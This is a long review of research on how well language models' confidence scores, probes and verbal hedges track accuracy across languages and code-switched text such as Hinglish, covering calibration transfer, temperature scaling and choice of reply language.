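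Another possibility is that the probes partly detect wordiness. In both languages, a long answer can fall below the threshold even if it is right, as in the third row of the Eiffel example. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested other detectors on English questions, with the same versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that some measures based only on answer length did as well as much more complex detectors. For Mistral, one detector that uses the probabilities a model gives to its own words had an AUROC of 0.852 with word-overlap labels, but only 0.584 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Those detectors were not trained on labelled answers, whereas a probe trained on word-overlap labels could learn to use length directly.

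Mistral's scores are uncertain because it gave so few faithful answers, only 17 to the 2,242 Hindi questions and at most 22 to the Hinglish ones. The highest score in the study, an AUROC of 0.991, comes from a probe trained on its Hindi answers and tested on its Hinglish ones. If the probe had ranked one of the faithful Hinglish answers last instead of first, its AUROC would have fallen by about 0.05.

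Singh also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe. For Mistral on Hinglish, the score before the answer dropped from 0.893 to 0.699, which Singh attributes to overfitting on so few examples. Llama had several hundred faithful answers in each language, so its scores of 0.898 to 0.963 are more reliable, though they have the same labelling problem.

### Probes in other languages

In May 2026, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov ran a similar experiment with better labels (*Shared Doubt*, 2026). They used GPT-4.1 models to judge whether each answer was right, so an answer's wording affected its label much less. Native speakers checked a sample of answers in each language, and the models' judgments matched theirs 90.3% of the time, though less often in Japanese.

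Their probe is also linear, but it reads a weighted average of all the layers, with weights that it learns in training. They trained it on answers to French questions and applied it to five other languages with no further training. The questions had no passage, so the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, had to answer from memory. They came from MKQA, a set of translated search queries, and from a multilingual version of MMLU without the answer options. These are the AUROC scores at the last token of the answer:

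| Test | Model | French | Spanish | English | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| MKQA | Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The French probe is clearly better than guessing in every language, so some of what it detects is common to all of them. Probes generally transferred less well to languages less like the one they were trained on. Kyriakou and colleagues also left out individual layers and found that the middle ones mattered most. Earlier research suggests that these layers depend less on the particular language.

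The study included neither Hindi nor mixed text, so it can't confirm Singh's result, but it does make the pattern in Singh's scores look unusual. The two studies' scores are fairly close in the language of training, at 0.76 to 0.82 for French and 0.81 to 0.89 for Singh's English at the same point. But the French probe mostly did worse in a new language and never gained more than 0.02, while Singh's English probes gained 0.05 to 0.11 on Hinglish. Different tasks could explain some of this, as could labels that are easier to predict in Hinglish than in English.

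Datta and colleagues had much less success with transfer from English to Hindi. They trained detectors on English answers from four Llama and Mistral models. On the questions about capitals, the average AUROC was 0.80 in English but only about 0.54 in Hindi, close to guessing. Detectors trained on Hindi answers reached 0.70. The detectors used only the final layer, which is probably more language-specific than the middle layers, so these results may understate what a better probe could do. Singh gives no score for English-trained probes on plain Hindi, so we can't tell whether those probes do any worse on Hinglish than on Hindi.

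An earlier detector also did well outside English. In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report AUROCs for Mistral 7B of 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. They used translated questions and no code-switched text. It isn't clear that they trained the detector on English alone, so these scores may not measure transfer from English.

A program that flags answers also needs good calibration, not just good ranking. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transferred less reliably than AUROC. For Llama on the Spanish MKQA questions, a probe trained on French had an AUROC of 0.77, only 0.04 below that of a probe trained on Spanish, but its expected calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.12 for the Spanish probe. A rule such as "flag any answer below 50%" could therefore work in French and fail badly in Spanish.

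Calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. By Singh's labels, Llama was right 86% of the time in English and 24% in Hinglish. A probe trained on English may therefore greatly overestimate how likely Hinglish answers are to be correct, even if it ranks them well. Singh reports only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

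## Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

No study appears to have measured how well calibrated language models are on code-switched text. The evidence below is therefore mostly indirect and comes from translated questions, each wholly in one language. When a change of language makes a model less accurate on these questions, it usually becomes less confident too, but often not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

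### Signs of doubt in real messages

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to direct evidence. It tested models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages about health that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to an Indian nonprofit. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali, and 1,774 of them were in Latin letters. Models had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell.

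The four best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all chose the same label for 56.8% of the romanised messages, 66.5% of those in Indian scripts and 68.2% of those in English. Khullar and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty, but it doesn't measure calibration, since four models can agree and all be wrong.

The kinds of error are more informative. For messages that were not emergencies, the models behaved as follows:

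| Label chosen | English | Indian scripts | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency (right) | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The models showed more doubt where they were less accurate. Their accuracy was 16 points lower on messages in Latin letters than on those in Indian scripts, and more than three quarters of that drop came from calling messages too vague. They also made the most dangerous mistake less often, labelling 15.3% of romanised emergencies as non-emergencies, compared with 21.2% of emergencies in Indian scripts.

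Much of that doubt was unjustified, though. One user wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month. GPT-4o labelled this too vague, but it labelled the equally brief "8month pregnancy tips" a non-emergency. The study doesn't separate romanised messages that contain English from those that don't, and people sent different messages in each script.

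The results were different for Urdu. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models labelled romanised Urdu and mixed Urdu-English text more consistently than any of the other datasets, including those in Urdu script. This is weak evidence, because the paper used only one romanised dataset and one mixed dataset, and the mixed one tested emotions instead of harm.

*Cyberbullying Detection in Hinglish Text Using MURIL and Explainable AI* (2025) reports confidence scores for Hinglish, though for a small classifier and not a chatbot. The classifier gave 950 messages the maximum confidence of 1.0 and only two a confidence of 0.5. Some of the confident labels were wrong. These counts can't show how well calibrated the classifier was, because measuring calibration also requires its accuracy at each level of confidence.

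### Confidence falls half as far

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight "decision models" in November 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each option in a fixed list, such as which tool an assistant should use or whether a request is harmful. Its confidence is the probability of the option it chooses. Programs often act on an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and pass other cases to a person or another model.

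The researchers tested models on 1,880 English items and their translations into 13 languages, giving 325 model-language pairs. Accuracy was lower than in English in every pair. It fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8. The models were well calibrated on average in English, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points. In 301 of the pairs, the model was more overconfident than in English.

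For each model, Du and colleagues then found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. Six of the 13 are shown here.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
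| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

The averages combine models with very different results. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

In most of the earlier experiments, accuracy on mixed text fell between accuracy in English and accuracy in the other language. If confidence behaves the same way, a Hinglish user should face a smaller version of the Hindi problem. But English words could raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy. That could easily happen with questions like the Mumbai one about IVF, where familiar English words misled the models.

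### A fixed threshold, with invented numbers

Suppose that mixing languages lowers a model's accuracy by 8 points and its confidence by 4, and that a program accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.85. In English, the model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.98, 300 with 0.90 and 200 with 0.60, and it is perfectly calibrated, so 880 of the 1,000 are right. The program accepts the 800 answers in the first two groups, of which 760, or 95%, are right.

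When users ask the same questions in mixed form, accuracy falls from 88% to 80% and average confidence from 88% to 84%. What happens next depends on which answers lose confidence:

- **An even loss.** Every answer loses 0.04, so the three levels become 0.94, 0.86 and 0.56. The program still accepts the same 800 answers. If each group is also 8 points less accurate, 696 of them are right.
- **An uneven loss.** Some answers drop to a lower level, which leaves 450 at 0.98, 230 at 0.90 and 320 at 0.60. If the accuracy of each group is 4 points below its confidence, the program accepts 680 answers and about 621 are right.

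| | English | Mixed, even loss | Mixed, uneven loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 800 | 800 | 680 |
| Wrong answers among them | 40 | 104 | 59 |
| Error rate | 5% | 13% | 9% |

The error rate rises in both cases, and the operator cannot tell this from the confidence scores. A similar case was measured in Tamil, where accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. The share of answers accepted fell from 86% to 80%, and the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%.

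### Some tasks lag more than others

The lag in confidence varied greatly with the task. These are average changes from English, in points:

| Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How one sentence relates to another (XNLI) | −9.8 | −4.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | −8.3 | −4.1 |
| Recognising toxic text (RTP-LX) | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| Recognising what a user wants (MASSIVE) | −5.5 | −3.1 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | −4.7 | −3.0 |
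| Recognising harmful requests (PolyGuardPrompts) | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Topic of a text (SIB-200) | −0.1 | 0.0 |

In maths, confidence fell by exactly as much as accuracy. It fell only about a fifth as much as accuracy for toxic text, and about a third as much for harmful requests. Over-confidence on safety tasks grew most in Swahili, by 11.6 points. A safety filter that blocks text above a fixed score may therefore need adjusting for each language more than a model that tutors maths does.

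Accuracy and confidence also fell more on human translations than on translations the researchers made with a language model. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2 on the human translations, compared with 0.6 and 0.7 on the model's. Because different tests used different kinds of translation, Du and colleagues also ran both kinds on the same items from XNLI and Belebele. Accuracy was higher on the model's translation in all 23 comparisons, and on XNLI it averaged 87.1%, compared with 81.2% on the human translations. The tested models also tended to be less overconfident on the model's translations.

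This matters for code-switching research because models write most of the test questions. If model-written Hinglish is as easy for other models as model-written Hindi seems to be, a calibration test on synthetic text would understate how miscalibrated models are for people who write their own Hinglish.

### Rescaling with one number

Confidence also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to 0.867 in the other languages, and from 0.895 to 0.853 for Tamil. Raising the threshold can bring the accuracy of accepted answers back to 95%, but it also rejects many right answers. In Tamil, the program could then accept only 60% of all answers, compared with 86% in English. Setting a new threshold also takes labelled examples, but 200 in the language concerned were enough to bring the accuracy of accepted answers to 94.7% on average.

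A different remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one fitted number, the temperature T. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the options, the new probability of option i is:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, so the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers.

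Du and colleagues reduced the average ECE from 0.041 to 0.029 by using a separate temperature for each language, fitted on 500 labelled items. A single temperature fitted on English items reduced it only to 0.038 and overcorrected in the other languages, where the models went from 2.7 points over-confident to 2.1 points under-confident.

Du and colleagues don't explain the overshoot, but their results suggest two possible causes. The English temperature was a bad fit for the two models built on Qwen3.5, whose ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.136, though those two can account for at most about half of the average under-confidence. English also had the higher ECE before the correction on the items used here, 0.052 compared with 0.041, so its temperature was probably a stronger correction than the other languages needed. These items included tests that exist in only some of the languages, so the mismatch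 may come from the questions as much as from the languages.

The same problem could arise with Hinglish, since a temperature fitted to English or Hindi might not suit it. Fitting one on a few hundred labelled Hinglish answers would be safer. Yang et al. (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found that a small set of cheaply translated examples improved calibration outside English.

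Some of the benefit of English training carried over. Du and colleagues trained the three base models, which had not yet had any decision training, on 24,000 items. The table shows how many points over-confidence grew outside English.

| Base model | Untrained | Trained on English only | Trained on 13 other languages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
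| Qwen3.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Training on English examples alone reduced the lag in all three models, but Gemma's change was below 1.0, which the researchers treat as noise. Adding other languages did not consistently reduce the lag further. The loss of accuracy was harder to reduce through training, and Qwen3.8 still lost 14.4 points in Tamil after training that included Tamil.

### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

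A low AUROC in another language may mean that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy in that language. It may also mean that the questions are simply harder for the model, since confidence may rank answers badly on hard questions in any language. Grimbly tried to separate these explanations in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (November 2026).

The main test was AfriMMLU, which has 500 exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, answered them. With token probabilities as the measure of confidence, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English.

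Grimbly rated each question's difficulty by how many of 5,226 other models had got the English version wrong, and then compared the languages in two ways:

1. **Equal accuracy.** Start with the hardest English questions and add easier ones until English accuracy matches African accuracy. The difference in AUROC almost disappears.
2. **Equal difficulty.** Sort the questions into ten groups by their English difficulty, compare the languages within each group, and average the results. Between 54% and 91% of the difference remains, depending on how Grimbly rated difficulty and weighted the groups.

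The first method removes the difference because in English, too, confidence is a poor guide to whether answers to hard questions are correct. English AUROC was only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of questions. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because the difference was unchanged when Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched.

The second method is also inconclusive, because a question that is easy in English may be hard in Yoruba. Even within the groups, the models were almost always less accurate in the African languages. Grimbly concludes that the remaining difference could come from weaker confidence or from the questions being harder for the model, and recommends reporting both the raw difference and one adjusted for difficulty.

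Tests of mixed text need the same care, because a lower AUROC in Hinglish than in English could come from the mixing or just from the lower accuracy. Two of Grimbly's results suggest that the difference would be smaller when part of a question is in English or needs no translation. On elementary maths questions, where the options are mostly numbers, the raw difference was about half as large. Machine-translating the questions into English removed about a quarter of the difference at equal difficulty.

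### Stated confidence and abstention

In the African languages, the models' verbalised confidence was less well calibrated than their token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429. In English the two were almost equal. The two measures used different prompts, which led to the same answer only 73% of the time in the African languages, but the extra error remained on questions where the answers matched. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15% of the answers GPT-4o expressed with strong certainty were wrong.

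Grimbly also measured how often a model would have to abstain to be as reliable as it is in English. For example, a model that gets 30% of the English questions wrong would answer the Yoruba questions it is most confident about first, and stop before its error rate went above 30%. On average, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions this way. If their confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, they could have answered 50.8% with the same answers. Poor ranking therefore caused about as many abstentions as poor accuracy did.

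Grimbly rescaled confidence separately for each model and language, which reduced the average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5%, because this kind of rescaling does not change how the answers rank by confidence. A Hinglish chatbot's confidence could likewise be well calibrated but of little use for deciding when to abstain. The loss would probably be much smaller, since models are usually far more accurate in Hinglish than these were in African languages.

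### Confidence from earlier layers

Confidence can fall more than accuracy does. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave translated exam questions to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.2% in English to an average of 41.2% in 14 other languages, while its confidence fell from 58.8% to 34.5%. It was under-confident in most of those 14 languages. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, was over-confident in English and all 14 others. The pattern in Du and colleagues' decision models may therefore not hold for a given chatbot.

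Zhou and colleagues also looked for better confidence scores inside the models. A model normally turns only its last layer's hidden state into output. The researchers applied the same output step to earlier layers and recorded the probability that each one gave to the model's final answer. The last layer was the best calibrated in English, but in nearly all the other languages a slightly earlier layer was better, from about the 24th of Llama's 32 onwards. They suggest that training centred on English distorts the last layer's confidence.

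Zhou and colleagues' best method picks a set of layers for each language and averages the probabilities. It cut Llama's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.224 to 0.060. But the method requires a language label for each question, and a Hinglish sentence has no single right label. They suggest choosing layers for each question instead, which they say could help with code-mixed text.

One method needs no language label, though it was not tested on mixed text. A small classifier chose a layer using only the confidence of every layer. This halved the ECE on maths problems outside English, from 0.384 to 0.192, but raised it in English from 0.148 to 0.201. On a mixed question, the method might improve or worsen calibration, depending on how much the model handles the question like English.

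The exact ECE figures may be unreliable. Mistral 7B scored 0.1% in Bengali on four-option questions, where guessing would give about 25%, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. The reported ECE of 0.497 for those answers is also too high to be the usual weighted average, which can't exceed the square root of the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong). Here that square root is 0.34. The researchers still found the same overall pattern with two other ways of scoring the answers.

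### Rewording the instruction

A confidence score can be stable without being good. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, in English only. They gave the instruction in ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and left the question unchanged. Confidence hardly changed with most of the methods.

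Verbalised confidence also hardly changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared their confidence scores. On two of the tests, the average difference in verbalised confidence was only 0.03 and 0.07 larger between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A useful score should separate answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon", which can't both be right.

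Standard measures can miss this fault. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues scored each answer only by how hard the question was, and the scores still achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Singh's probes at the end of the prompt have a similar limitation, since they also work without the answer.

This could be a particular problem when a model misreads mixed text, as several did with the woman in Mumbai who was trying for a baby. If confidence depends mainly on how easy a question looks, a model that misreads a question as an easy one may be very confident. Xia and colleagues never changed the wording or language of the questions, so their results can't show how often this happens.

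### Newer models and local questions

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to state their confidence after answering. The questions were English trivia, the same trivia translated into Marathi, and 201 new questions that Marathi speakers wrote about regional news. One of these asks where in Nashik the National Green Tribunal stopped tree-felling in 2022.

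| Questions | GPT-5.4, ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| Local Marathi questions | 0.287 | 0.255 |

Translation barely affected GPT-5.4 and made Claude somewhat worse, but both did much worse on the local questions, where their AUROC was also low (0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Claude). Kale points out that the local questions differ from the translated ones in more than their subject. Human graders also scored the local answers and gave partial credit, so the comparison isn't exact.

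The result still matters for mixed text, because people often switch languages to name local things, as the Korean learners of English did. A test that mixes Hindi into general trivia could show good calibration but leave out the questions on which users most need a warning.

Models also differ widely in how often they abstain, as Haas and colleagues found in English. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. If two models each lacked the answer to 40 questions out of 100, and one guessed on 60% of those and the other on 5%, the first would give 24 false answers and the second would give two. A finding about one model's guesses in Hinglish may therefore not apply to another. Researchers could find out whether models that are cautious in English are also cautious in Hindi and Hinglish by asking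 the same questions in all three and publishing how many each model attempted.

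## Hedging and the language of the reply

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so users have to judge the model's confidence from phrases such as "I think" or "definitely". When a question mixes languages, the model has to choose a language for the reply, and an expression of doubt may sound stronger in one language than in the other. Researchers have studied the choice of reply language and the strength of hedges in different languages separately, but no published study appears to have counted hedges in replies to mixed questions.

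### Choosing the reply language

People who mix languages seldom say which language they want the reply in. Oh and colleagues found 335 mixed Korean-English conversations in WildChat, and users specified a reply language in only 45 of them (about 13%). Many of those 45 were requests for translation.

Oh and colleagues' benchmark, OLA, tests whether models can work out which language the user expects. The simple part has 537 questions in which GPT-4o replaced some nouns with Korean or English ones. Three native speakers of English and three of Korean said which language they would expect in reply and how much the wrong one would bother them. Oh and colleagues kept a question if at least two annotators agreed, and they treat the matrix language as the correct language for the reply. For over 92% of the questions, annotators said a reply in the wrong language would annoy them enough to specify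 the language next time or reject the reply.

The harder part has 1,110 prompts that pair an instruction in one language with a text in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks for edits to an English draft wants the edited text in English.

The five models, all from 2024 or 2025, replied in the expected language to 61–86% of the simple questions and 58–68% of the harder prompts. When the prompt named a language, they almost always used it, so they were able to write in either one.

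The errors on the simple questions went mostly one way. At least 97% of replies to Korean questions with English nouns were in Korean. English questions with a few foreign nouns often got a reply in the foreign language. This table shows how often the models answered such questions in English:

| Model | Korean nouns | Chinese nouns | Indonesian nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 37% | 42% |
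| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 72% | 79% | 44% |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 54% | 32% | 31% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the Korean figures are two to four points higher. The expected language is also less certain for Chinese and Indonesian, where no annotators checked it. But Indonesian uses Latin letters, so a change of script can't be the only cause.

Most of the wrong replies to English questions were in Korean from the start. Some Korean replies contained words or whole sentences in a third language, and one OLMo reply had most of the word "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters. Others read like literal translations from English. If models also translate hedges literally, a Korean reader may find them odd or take them as stronger or weaker than the English originals, though Oh and colleagues did not examine hedges.

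### Reasoning, rules and training

The language of the reply seems to depend on superficial cues. When English questions contained Korean nouns, the models were more likely to reply in Korean if more of the characters were Korean or if the last word was Korean. The language of the first word had no comparable effect.

Step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. Oh and colleagues told the models to choose a language, briefly explain the choice and then answer. Most models did worse on the simple questions than they had without this step. On average, over 92% of the replies were in the language the model had just chosen, so the models usually went wrong by choosing the wrong language.

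Instructing the models to identify the matrix language and reply in it had very uneven effects. On English questions with Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 22% to over 96% and GPT-5.1 from 24% to 41%, while Qwen 2.5 fell from 75% to 26%. Adding four worked examples raised Gemini to 99% but lowered GPT-5.1 to 17% and Qwen to 3%.

Oh and colleagues also trained OLMo 3.1 further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred reply in each pair of replies. They made 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed questions, each with one reply in the matrix language and one that was not.

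| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English question, Korean nouns | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean question, English nouns | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| English question, Chinese nouns | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |

The paper's text gives the first gain as 54.3% to 62.1%, which is about the same size. The training pairs contained no Chinese, so what the model learned carries over to other languages. It also kept answering Korean questions in Korean, so it had not simply become more likely to write in English. After training, however, it still replied in the wrong language to a third of the English questions with Korean nouns, and it did worse on one kind of prompt.

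### The same question from different users

A reply in the question's matrix language may not suit every user. A Korean speaker with limited English might write an English question with Korean nouns and still want the explanation in Korean. Jang and colleagues therefore put an invented conversation before each question, from which a model could infer how well the user knew each language. They expected the model to reply mainly in the user's first language, or to follow the question's matrix language if the user was fully bilingual. When 25 Korean-English bilinguals picked suitable replies for these users, 71% of their choices matched this rule.

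Two small open-weight models, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and Qwen3.5 9B, mostly ignored the conversation and replied in the question's matrix language, so the bias towards Korean in OLA is not universal. EXAONE and Qwen chose a suitable language about 64% and 65% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 63% of the time when it had to infer the user's background. All three scores were below the 67% that a program would get by always copying the question's matrix language, which is right for every fully bilingual user and half of the others. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 78% when the prompt described the user.

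Bush and colleagues saw similar failures in real conversations. Because of OLA's results, they had instructed their chatbot to reply in the language of each student's latest message. It still answered one student's English message in Dutch. Another student wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish, and typed "Speak Papiamentu!" Few of the students' language switches followed such a mismatch, so mismatches were probably uncommon.

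### Confident phrases in five languages

The choice of language matters for honesty because models sound more certain in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou gave 7,494 exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included ten worked examples, half with a phrase expressing confidence and half with one expressing doubt. Crowdworkers rated the phrases in GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the phrases in Llama's answers.

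In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Strong phrases made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The researchers note that these differences broadly match how people use these languages. A model that answers a Japanese-English question in Japanese may therefore sound doubtful where it would have sounded fairly sure in English, even though its knowledge is the same.

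These figures don't show how often GPT-4o hedges in ordinary use. They cover only the answers that included a phrase, and the worked examples prompted the model to include one. Even so, 71% of its English answers and 77% of its Mandarin answers had none.

Answers with strong phrases were often wrong. The table compares GPT-4o's overall error rate with its error rate when it used a strong phrase. The last row shows how often people in a second experiment relied on strong phrases.

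| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Answers with a strong phrase wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Readers relied on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% | not tested |

GPT-4o's answers with a strong phrase were wrong more often outside English, but so were its answers in general. In all five languages, its error rate was six to eight percentage points lower for answers with a strong phrase. Its confident wording was therefore about equally informative in each language, and most of the extra risk outside English came from its lower accuracy there. Llama 3.1 8B's confident wording was almost uninformative. In German, 77% of its answers were wrong, both overall and among those with a strong phrase.

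### Whether readers act on a hedge

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 French-English, 45 German-English and 45 Japanese-English bilinguals. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely…", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. Each person did this for 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language.

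Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase expressing its confidence was weak, moderate or strong. The researchers suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers give them less weight as a sign of doubt. If so, GPT-4o's frequent Japanese hedges protect readers less than they seem to. People relied even more on plain answers, which had no such phrase, than on strongly worded ones, so leaving out a hedge can mislead readers as much as adding "definitely".

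To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied two of the rates above:

Overreliance risk = share of strong answers that are wrong × share of strong answers that readers rely on

For GPT-4o this is 0.149 × 0.789, or about 11.7%, in Japanese and 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5%, in English. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions, and because people may be warier of the answers that are wrong. They apply only to answers that contain a strong phrase and don't account for how often a model uses one.

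### The strength of a hedge

None of those languages was Hindi, but *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) covered it along with English, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence. Native speakers rated 80 answers per language, giving the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to assign to each one. For example, "I am quite sure the answer is A" might get 60 to 90%.

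| Language | Average lowest | Average highest | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 61 | 23 |
| Hindi | 39 | 68 | 29 |
| Italian | 47 | 69 | 22 |
| Japanese | 34 | 60 | 26 |

Hindi had the widest range of the seven languages, which suggests that readers found its hedges the vaguest. Hindi and Italian speakers also gave higher ratings than English speakers to the phrases meant to show the least confidence. A Hindi reply meant to express strong doubt may therefore sound more confident than the same reply in English.

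The Hindi result comes from only seven people. Terranova and colleagues removed three of the original ten for failing a check, for example by giving a phrase meant to express doubt a maximum probability above 60. That check may catch careless annotators, but it could also exclude people who interpret hedges differently. GPT-5 mini also wrote separate phrases in each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from its wording.

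Readers of the same language can also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. The Japanese sentence 本当に自信はないのですが、一応Bとします means "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some annotators apparently rated its confidence near zero, while others rated it low to moderate. Ratings split this way for 25% of the Japanese phrases, 14% of the English and 13% of the Hindi.

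The two studies measured different things, so their results for Japanese can both hold even though they seem to conflict. Terranova and colleagues' annotators judged how sure the AI sounded, and the Japanese annotators rated the most confident phrases lower than speakers of the other languages did. The bilinguals in the earlier experiment decided whether to use the AI's answer, and they relied on strong phrases more in Japanese than in English. Someone may notice a hedge in an answer about the capital of Kiribati and still not check it.

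### Stated doubt and internal confidence

A hedge also has to match the model's internal confidence. Terranova and colleagues compared internal confidence, stated confidence and the confidence that readers perceive in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured internal confidence by the probability of the chosen option, and by how often the model gave the same answer in ten attempts. For stated confidence, models gave either a percentage or a hedge. A program then estimated the range of confidence that readers would perceive in each hedge, using people's ratings of the most similar phrases.

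On multiple-choice questions, option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges and finally percentages. English was the best-calibrated language overall. Asking for a hedge seemed to make the option probabilities less well calibrated. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 with an ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the model had to add a hedge after seeing worked examples.

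Hedges had a lower error (0.49) than token probabilities (0.54) when five of the models had to answer without options, as chatbots normally do, reversing the earlier order. Neither was much use for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probabilities. The models got only about a quarter of these questions right, so the result may not hold for easier ones.

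Larger models have a similar problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the leading models' wording only weakly reflects their internal confidence. They typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Internal confidence here is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the original, so if three of ten repeats contradict it, confidence is 0.7.

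English is not always the best language for getting models to express doubt, though. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested whether models say a maths problem has no solution when their internal states indicate that they have detected this. Gemma and Qwen models did so more often in French and Greek than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B did so most often in English. Telling the models to consider whether a problem was solvable helped all of them, but least in English. Some models could therefore express doubt more often when replying in the user's other language, and others less often.

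### One Hinglish question, step by step

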